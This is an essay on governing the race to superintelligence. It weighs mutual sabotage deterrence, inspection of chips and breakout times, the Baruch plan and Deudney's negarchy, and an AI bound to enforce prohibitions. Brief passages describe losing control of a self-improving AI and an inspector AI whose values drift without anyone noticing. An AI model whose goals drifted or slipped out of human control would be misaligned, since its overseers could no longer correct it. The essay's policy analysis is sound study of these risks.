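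But courts decide what "reasonable" means, and no court could settle such a dispute between Washington and Beijing. A vague line also works best when nobody has much reason to approach it. A government can easily avoid blacking out another country's cities, but AI companies have commercial reasons to automate a little more of their research every month, so they would keep testing a vague line without meaning to challenge anyone.

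Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than what software does. But the world would have to delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if recursion proved too fast, so the two sides differ less on this point than the papers' titles suggest.

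### Can rivals see each other's progress?

The fullest criticism on this point is Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers.) Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Progress may also come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may happen in many laboratories at once. Spying creates another problem, because an agent who can tell how far a project has got can probably steal its secrets too.

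An invented example shows why poor visibility is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival has begun a recursion. A state's spies would detect a real one 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. An alarm would then have a 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%, chance of being real. Attacking would still be the better choice if missing a real recursion were more than 5.5 times as bad as attacking an innocent project, assuming that the attack would work. A government that expects to lose its independence could easily think so, and about 85% of its attacks would then be mistakes. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives it a reason to attack first.

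Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, since frightened governments might attack anyway, and agreed inspections and a clear escalation ladder should reduce mistakes. But their reply doesn't solve the visibility problem. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Spying could solve this only if it worked well enough without inspections.

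Evidence from late 2026 strengthens Arnold's case. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their benchmark scores. Those models were trained with about 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, so the largest used a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. A correlation over so wide a range is of little use for judging which of two leading projects is ahead. Better algorithms may also explain part of the correlation, because developers improved them over the same years that they increased computing power.

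On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Regulations commonly use 10²⁶ as a threshold, and Anthropic now recommends lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ["Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models trained on under 10²⁶ FLOPs"], 2026).

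A lower computing threshold would help only for a while. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset roughly 15 months of these efficiency gains.

This led backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, to worry that unmonitored computing clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that a model in the class of Claude Fable 5, released in June, would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods. If he is right, the most dangerous projects are large enough to find for now. A recursion would also need a great deal of hardware to run thousands of AI researchers. Satellites could show a rival where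 that hardware was, but not whether it was being used to design a successor or to answer customers' questions.

Other measures are incomplete too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because later training had improved them by different amounts. Public releases also lag behind internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models") noted that Kaplan's charts included an unreleased November model well ahead of anything the company had on sale.

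Even outsiders whom a company invites in can struggle to judge its progress. The evaluation group METR spent part of autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A foreign spy who stole every document might therefore still be unable to tell how fast the company was progressing.

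### Would sabotage be enough?

Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause delay. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects and both carry on more slowly. He admits that the sample of games is small.

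The effect of sabotage on a rival's AI project depends partly on how often a state can repeat it. If an attack every six months sets the project back by two months, the project advances at two-thirds of its former speed. Sabotage stops the project only if each attack sets it back by at least as much time as passes before the next one. If both sides slow down equally, the side that would have won without sabotage still wins.

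Three analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, raised a further problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. In a simple model, let *V* be the value of dominance, *c* the cost of an attempt, and *q* the chance that the project survives sabotage. A government that cares only about the average result goes ahead when *qV* > *c*. If dominance is worth 100 times the cost of trying, sabotage must succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it. The saboteur can raise *c* by threatening other things the government values, but that means escalating towards war.

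Abecassis acknowledges that leaders may be more cautious than they are in this model. They may also value the prize less if they think they would probably lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion, and a government that agreed with them would need little deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they only slow the race, and somebody could still win it. Whether the delay is worth the danger depends on what governments do with the time.

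Wildeford and Delaney also objected that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer persuasively that nuclear deterrence requires identifying an attacker in order to punish it, whereas MAIM works by preventing the forbidden act. Sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not the victim knows who was responsible.

Prevention has to work in time, however, because there may be no second chance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases formally. In a nuclear standoff, let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* a fixed cost. Striking becomes worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

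(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *π* is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth more than 910, about nine times the damage. A state that waits is also fairly safe. The paper's model of a race to powerful AI has neither protection. A loser cannot retaliate against a winner that dominates it completely, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the state that waited suffers too.

### Who deters the saboteur?

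A state that threatens to attack a rival's data centres may be threatened in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China might accept the risk of American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja had used a similar American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. Their example supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument at least as well, because a warning that protects the power grid could also protect a data centre.

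Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They accept that a government might take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, especially if it could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way. The threat is therefore most believable when sabotage has the least time to work.

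The RAND analysts called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence and say the real aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. That state would probably say it was defending itself against a rival with the same ambition. Without an authority that both accept, the two states could keep arguing over who started it while the attacks grew worse.

Some recent American proposals would make sabotage harder, contrary to what MAIM recommends. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to specific penalties, such as sanctions, for the theft or sabotage of American AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two RAND analysts propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Like MAIM, they draw on the Cold War, but their model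 is the forces that could survive a first strike. Resilience gives a state less reason to panic, because no single attack can cripple it. It also makes a bid for dominance harder to stop, because a resilient AI project can continue until it overtakes its rivals, unlike a missile force, which can only threaten them.

### Why hold back?

A threat works only if obeying it makes a state safer. If a government expects an even chance of attack after it complies, the threat gives it only half as much reason to do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes rivals' fear that a country with a decisive lead would use it to destroy their independence, which the paper calls "trampling". An American government that wanted China to hold back would have to show that it was holding back too, which again raises the problem of seeing inside laboratories.

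Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. Both may be right, because states can easily break assurances that nobody enforces, but they also have little reason to give in to a threat unless they are assured that doing so will spare them.

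### Whom would it protect?

If MAIM worked, no state could use AI to rule the others. Like any balance of power, though, it would protect governments much more than their citizens. The United States and China would supervise each other's most ambitious projects, but nobody would supervise what either did with less powerful AI at home. A surveillance system that kept a dictator in office forever might never provoke sabotage. Countries unable to sabotage a great power's project would depend on others to do it.

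Small groups are harder to deter, because a terrorist who doesn't own a data centre has little to fear from a threat to destroy one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With help from capable AI, a similar group might make a pathogen that spreads by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep the means of destruction from people whom threats cannot deter.

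Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would record every transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A chip could estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it had been moved to a prohibited country. Developers would guard their most capable models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests. Few companies can make the best chips, so governments could start with a manageable number of them.

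This plan also weakens as training requires less computing power. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 300 in two years. Chip controls can delay a small group while others prepare defences, but they cannot keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They also fail wherever a careless government doesn't enforce them.

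The two halves of the strategy also conflict over how secure AI laboratories should be. Nonproliferation requires keeping criminals out, while MAIM requires that rival governments can still spy on the laboratories and sabotage them. Both are possible as long as intelligence agencies are much better at breaking in than anyone else, but AI that gave small groups the skills of a national spy service would close that gap.

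## Could powers that inspect one another enforce a ban with no authority above them?

Under MAIM, rivals would monitor one another mainly by spying and stop one another by sabotage. They could instead agree to give up the most dangerous capabilities and admit each other's inspectors, and decide in advance how to respond to cheating. They would then have to enforce the agreement together, as a guardian otherwise would, even if the strongest of them cheated.

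### Neither anarchy nor hierarchy

Daniel Deudney has developed this idea furthest, above all in his book *Bounding Power*. He calls such an order negarchy. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, contrasts negarchy with anarchy, which has no authoritative order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination.

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy intolerable, because states can destroy one another within an hour and even the largest cannot protect its people, but he does not think a world state is the answer. He recounts in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) that early supporters of a world state knew it might become a despotism and proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016), he says that neither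 conquest nor an outside enemy is likely to create a world state.

Deudney therefore distinguishes world government from a world state. A world state would collect everyone's nuclear weapons, and people would then have to find a way to control that state. He would instead leave nobody with a usable nuclear weapon.

His union would begin with an inventory of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium. This material would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium, and instruments can detect its radiation. Members would stop making more and dismantle every deployed weapon. Each would keep the means to rebuild a few at remote, heavily fortified sites. The sites would be alike in every country, and the other members would monitor them. Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse, because a leader who decided to use a nuclear weapon would first have to rebuild one.

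Several "concurrent authorities" would have to consent before a rebuilt weapon could be used. In one version, as the interviewer summarizes it, a global agency holds part of the launch codes and releases them only if certain criteria are met. Members would write matching limits into their own constitutions, and courts could try leaders personally for breaking those limits. Deudney also suggests occasionally exploding a bomb in a remote place, with the responsible leaders seated as close as is safe, to remind them what they are in charge of.

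The union's institutions would have almost no force, and members could leave. Anyone who captured its headquarters would gain some records and part of a code, rather than the arsenal they would gain by capturing a world state.

Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. The union kept peace among its members for some seventy years, then broke apart in a war that killed about 700,000 people. Its limits on central power also helped to protect slavery. The union is an encouraging precedent for peace among suspicious neighbours, but a poor one for making that peace last or for securing the liberty of everyone under it.

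### Would it be American rule?

Craig objects that illiberal powers would see Deudney's union as a "Pax Americana". The objection has some grounds, because in 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry called for American power to promote the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Russia and China would not disarm under a regime that the United States ran. Deudney could wait for them to become liberal, but he says the danger is urgent. The United States could try to build forces capable of disarming them, but success would create the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. A union without Russia and China would have to stay armed against them, which is roughly the present situation.

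Deudney's 2024 design answers part of this objection. It has no leading state or central army, and Chinese monitors would have the same access to American sites as American monitors had to Chinese ones. A government also does not have to be liberal to accept inspection. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the Communist Party still ruled alone, although its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unusually receptive to such ideas. Equal access also requires a secretive government to reveal more than an open one, which has already published much of what inspectors would learn.

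Craig's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, a union would need much of the power of a state to prevent secret rearmament. He doubts that anyone would disarm if the union lacked that power, and his main evidence comes from 1946.

### The plan of 1946

Early that year, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to devise a policy for the international control of atomic energy. According to the introduction to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson got the technical help he wanted from a board led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board's most influential member was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Its work, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March.

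The board did not believe ordinary inspection would work, because if nations ran their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would constantly have to judge whether a legitimate plant had a secret purpose. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board's proposal for an Atomic Development Authority that would take over the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their reasons. The authority would also do research, so its staff would know enough to recognize a new danger. In its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee preferred an agency with such "affirmative powers" to one with "merely police-like powers".

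The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own. This arrangement was close to a negarchy. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its knowledge and finally its bombs only in stages, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory early on.

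President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told its Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made two important changes to the plan. The United States would hand over nothing until a thorough inspection system was working, and the Security Council would punish violators without any member being able to veto the punishment.

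The American government knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project, and Stalin was aware of this. Craig argues that under Baruch's terms the Soviet Union would have been inviting the Council to act against it, in the name of the United Nations and mostly with American forces. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed its order by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks first, and to work out the details of control later.

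A veto over inspection has different effects from a veto over punishment. United Nations (1946) records Mexico's proposed wording that no government could use a veto to "obstruct the course of control or inspection". That rule would have kept information flowing. Removing the veto over punishment would have achieved less than it seemed to, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with it. If the United States was willing to fight, it could have done so despite a Soviet veto, and removing the veto would not have helped it win.

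The Americans also had doubts. A 1946 paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since published by the State Department, warned that civilian atomic energy would bring any country close to having a bomb, and that no realistic system of inspection was yet in sight. Baruch's team had not decided whether any bombs should remain. In discussions the State Department also published, his colleague John Hancock thought the problem would be easier if none did, but that left open how to deal with a violator.

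The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of 1946. By early 1947, the Department of Energy says, the plan had no real chance of adoption, though talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949. A much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Although *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period, finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support, such schemes can evidently still fail.

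Craig concludes that neither side would have disarmed for anything less than an authoritative world government. The episode does show how demanding frightened states are. But a bargain was especially hard to reach in 1946, because only one side had the bomb, so any order of steps favoured one of them, and neither had satellites to check on the other. Two states with similar arsenals and decades of experience with inspection would start from a better position, though they would have more weapons to account for.

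### When a 99% guarantee is too weak

The Joint Chiefs, Craig reports, did not think a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating was good enough. That sounds unreasonable, but it can follow from the stakes. Let *B* be what a state gains from cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

The expected payoff from cheating is negative only when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). Inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the cheat if the gain equals the loss, and a better than 99% chance if the gain is 99 times the loss. A state that secretly built the only atomic bombs in a disarmed world might gain enormous power, while one caught early might lose only a factory and some trade.

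An honest state that joins a ban with a 99% guarantee of compliance still has a 1% chance of facing a rival with a secret monopoly on the banned weapon. It should stay out if that outcome would be more than a hundred times as bad as the ban is good. In 1946 the United States had less to gain from a ban than any other country because it had the only atomic bombs.

More inspections raise the chance of detection, but slowly. If each visit has an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden plant, 20 visits have an 88% chance, and it takes 44 to reach 99%. Visits aren't independent, since a team will probably miss a hiding place that the last team missed. It may therefore be easier to change what a member gains by cheating or loses if caught. When the gain is 99 times the loss, deterrence requires a 99% chance of detection. Making the loss ten times as large lowers that to about 91%, and also cutting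 the gain to a tenth lowers it to about 50%.

### Faster than breakout

Catching a cheat is useless if it happens too late. The time needed to detect a violation, decide what to do and carry out the response must add up to less than the time the violator needs for breakout:

detection + decision + response < breakout.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. They reasoned that inspectors might notice a violation within weeks, which would leave most of the year for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack.

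Pathogens are much harder to control through mutual inspection. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of workers. Western governments did not learn the programme's true size until people defected. A small team working on one pathogen would leave even fewer traces.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in a 1962 essay on deterrence and total disarmament that disarmed states could deter one another through their ability to rearm. Disarmament does not make people forget how to build weapons, so a would-be aggressor would have to expect its victims to start building too. In his view, the safety of a disarmed world depended on whether a small head start would be decisive. If it would, a disarmed world could be more dangerous than an armed one, since a state that merely suspected its rival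 of rearming would have to hurry to do the same.

Deudney's identical rebuilding sites put this idea into practice, but they cannot satisfy the time condition. If every member, including the violator, needs 60 days to rebuild its weapons, and the others take one day to notice and two to decide, they finish three days after the violator. Since the sites do not prevent a breakout, they must make it not worth attempting. A violator with a handful of bombs and a three-day monopoly would have to destroy well-defended sites in several countries at once, or face retaliation soon afterwards. This reduces *B* in the detection formula.

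Schelling later had little enthusiasm for such a world. In 2009 he described a dozen countries with plans to rebuild weapons at a moment's notice and to seize or destroy each other's facilities, and every crisis threatening to become a nuclear one. Fortified sites and constant monitoring would reduce that danger. But a disarmed country would have to build weapons before it could retaliate, while today's missile submarines can survive a surprise attack.

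### Inspecting chips

Specialized chips are again the best candidate for inspection under an AI ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras.

Learning what the chips are doing is harder. An owner could record every job and inspectors could rerun a sample, but nobody has yet built computers that two hostile governments would both trust for the reruns. Another method is to limit how fast data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not easily combine to train a large model. Inspectors could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to check its work. Scher and Thiergart thought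 engineers might design and test such a processor in under two years, but most of their methods would need years of research first. They still thought that many agreements could be verified soon, given enough political will and access, because inspectors on site can often make up for missing technology.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site.

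These numbers make it possible to estimate breakout times. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then take five years to reach the limit, so ignoring small clusters is fairly safe. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days. Under the draft, a member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's council calling for an inspection. With a day for the vote, these steps take a week, which leaves about three weeks to notice the cluster and shut it down.

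A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips would pass the limit in seven hours. The limit leaves a safety margin, however. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, the same site would need another month to train one. But if training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that month will shrink to five days after one year and less than one day after two. Members can lower the limit, but then they must monitor ever smaller clusters. Otherwise they must slow the research that makes training more efficient, which the draft would also do.

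### Who acts against a violator?

A council of 15 would govern the draft's agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but a majority could order an inspection and nobody could veto it. The council could demand that a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows any member to act against a violator by sabotaging its project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The council would review the action afterwards.

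This is MAIM with a treaty added. The treaty would define the forbidden act, supply evidence from inspectors, prohibit using an attack to annex territory, and commit other members not to retaliate. These terms would improve on MAIM, since much of its danger comes from vague red lines and poor information. But the other members know that a nuclear power under attack might ignore its promise not to retaliate.

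*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes the less hopeful assumption that NATO's members and China sign an agreement but none of them can halt another's project. They would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state values its reputation partly because it wants others to trade with it, and Finke notes that advanced AI might reduce the need for trade. If so, concern for its reputation would restrain a state less as it got closer to a breakthrough.

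Off-switches could make the response much faster. Under a proposed multi-sovereign form of deterrence, members would move most of their advanced chips to a few sites under an international organization. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off a site remotely. The strongest states could also destroy a site, as under MAIM. Because the threshold is so low, a violator could not protect itself by bribing a few members, and members could act even if a hostile group took control of the organization.

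A working switch would cut the response time to seconds. Nobody has yet shown that one could withstand tampering by a government that had the chips and months to study them. A bloc with 30% of the votes could also misuse the switch by threatening to turn off computers that other countries' hospitals and banks depend on. This danger is smaller than that of a captured army, because nobody can occupy a country with a switch.

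None of this works as well against a leading member. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Its allies protested but did not punish it. In 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of a violation, and nobody forced either country back into compliance. When a great power breaks or abandons an arms agreement, the agreement usually ends.

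A coalition therefore has to be safe even if it collapses. A nuclear union with rebuilding sites might be safe, because its members would return to something like today's deterrence. An AI ban is less safe, because its collapse would restart the race with one member ahead. Finke assumes that America leads China by about seven months. If AI had begun to improve itself, a lead of that size might be decisive, the case that worried Schelling. The leader would also lose least if the others responded to its cheating by ending the ban, so that threat would deter it least. Pooling chips and sharing results among the members would shrink the lead, but the leader would have to agree to that at the start.

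The rules for leaving raise a similar problem. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. Even after it left, other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could leave and respond if an outsider began to catch up. But if a member can also build one in four months, the others would have no time to decide what to do. A longer notice period would give them that time but delay members' response to an outsider.

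### What inspection costs, and whom it protects

Inspection interferes least with daily life when it concerns rare materials. Inspectors can watch uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors without watching many people. Ordinary laboratories can handle dangerous pathogens, so enforcing a biological ban would require inspecting many more workplaces.

Besides controlling chips, MIRI's draft AI ban restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and any approach to AI other than machine learning. Members could not fund, teach or publish work that the agency banned. Inspectors might interview researchers and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. The number of people under close watch could be small at first. The draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget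 to build a frontier model. But the controls also cover neighbouring fields, and many more people can find ways to make training cheaper.

If delay was dangerous, the agency's director could immediately change which research was restricted, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A scientist's lawful work might therefore become illegal overnight, on the orders of an official her country had not chosen. That would be hard to reconcile with freedom as non-domination. Fixed categories and a right of appeal to a court would help, though they would slow the agency's response to a new discovery.

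Mutual inspection could also protect people from their own governments. Members would have to shield whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, which would give a scientist in a dictatorship foreign allies if she could get out. Deudney's concurrent authorities would end a single president's power to launch a nuclear war. Beyond these narrow protections, members would do little for each other's citizens, and a government that imprisoned its critics could still pass every inspection.

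Members would get more protection from one another. A faction that captured the inspectorate could harass members with false accusations, but the inspectorate would have no army, and members could expel its staff or leave. A single guardian's subjects would have neither option. But the strongest members would still have their own armies and could collude. To countries that refused to join, a united coalition would look much like a single guardian. Under the draft, they would lose access to advanced chips, would have no vote in the agency, and could face attack if they tried to build superintelligence.

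## Could an AI be bound to enforce only a short list of prohibitions?

A coalition's strongest members can collude or break their own ban because they still command their own armies. A bound AI would take away that choice. Governments would agree on a short list of things nobody may do, build an AI to enforce it, and give the AI enough force to overcome anyone who resisted. Everything else would remain allowed. Unlike a king, the AI would not grow old, and its builders could copy and test it. But somebody has to interpret the list in each new case, and if the AI got that wrong, nobody could stop it.

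### The Sysop and the nanny

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called his version the "Sysop Scenario", after the system operators who run computer networks. A superintelligent AI would serve as a kind of operating system for the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, the attempt would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky used the scenario to argue that an all-powerful enforcer need not be meddlesome, though he admitted that it sounded like a child's fantasy.

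He had two reasons for preferring one enforcer to many communities, each run by its own AI. If people kept creating such AIs, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. And if every community had perfect defences, the rulers of one could torture its members and no outsider could stop them. A catastrophe floor would deal with the aggressor but not with the torturers, who threaten nobody outside their community, unless it included a rule against cruelty. Many people would want that rule and then other rules, so there would be pressure from the start to lengthen the list.

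Yudkowsky expected a benevolent AI to work out for itself whether the world needed a Sysop, and he did not propose to bind it to this plan. Bostrom imagined an almost unnoticeable machine that upholds only "certain background conditions" such as security. This is closer to a bound enforcer, but he did not explain how anyone would confine it to those conditions.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) suggested some constraints in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge robot force. It would hold back dangerous technology until people knew how to create a far more powerful AI safely. Its built-in goals would discourage it from changing those goals, from quickly making itself smarter, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose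 if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Some of the nanny's other goals went well beyond preventing catastrophe. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. Goertzel's later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that holds back superintelligence for ever.

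*Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence, which would make it a poor shortcut. *AGI and Lock-in* offers reasons to think that a narrower enforcer would be easier to build. It could be about as intelligent as a person, and it could be slow and expensive, because an enforcer that already dominated the world could forbid faster, less trustworthy rivals. It also would not have to share its makers' view of every borderline case, as long as it stopped all flagrant uses of weapons of mass destruction and rarely interfered with ordinary life. These differences would make the task easier, but an enforcer can forbid its rivals only once it is in control, so somebody would have to build it while still competing with them.

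### One laboratory, thirty years on

The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* could keep to almost any goal, such as a weapons ban, democratic government or reverence for a particular religion. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarizes the design in four steps: align an AI with a constitution, give it the power to enforce that constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions have not strayed.

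Suppose the world's governments adopt a single rule forbidding anyone to make a pathogen able to kill more than 100 million people. Thirty years later, a laboratory is working on a vaccine against every strain of influenza. To test it, the researchers want to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads between ferrets. They say the altered virus would not spread between people, and they may be right.

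No wording could have settled this in advance, so before the ban took effect, the founders would have trained an AI that questioned them at length about difficult cases. It might have asked whether a virus counts if it is one mutation away from spreading between people, or how much danger a vaccine is worth. A stored mind could answer questions about new technology, which the people who wrote the Bible cannot do because they did not record enough of what they thought. MacAskill compares consulting it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

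Thirty years of storage might damage that mind, and a small change could alter its judgement. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies has a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and the majority of five has a 0.001% chance. Calculations need similar protection, since an error at one step can spoil all the later ones. The duplication they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it. The copies would also have to be far apart, because an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building.

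An AI's goals can change as it learns, even if they were stored accurately. Suppose an AI inspector has worked at the laboratory for eight years. It has had to learn a lot of virology, and it may also have absorbed the researchers' confidence that nothing will go wrong. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and if an AI's are too, new experience could shift them without anyone intending it. The institution would therefore start up fresh copies of the original AI, which have never worked at the laboratory, and have them decide the case instead of the inspector.

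Those copies would know nothing about the past thirty years of virology, and whoever briefed them could sway them. The design deals with this by briefing many copies in different ways, letting some comment on what the others should hear, and having them discuss the case before they vote. For example, out of 99 copies, a third might hear first about the lives the vaccine might save, a third might hear first about the danger, and a third might see the experimental data first. If 90 copies vote to forbid the experiment, with similar majorities in each group, the answer is fairly clear. If most of the first group would permit it and most of the second would forbid it, the order of the evidence is deciding the vote, and the copies would agree that it shouldn't. The institution could then fall back on an imperfect but safe option, such as letting the vaccine work continue without the ferret virus.

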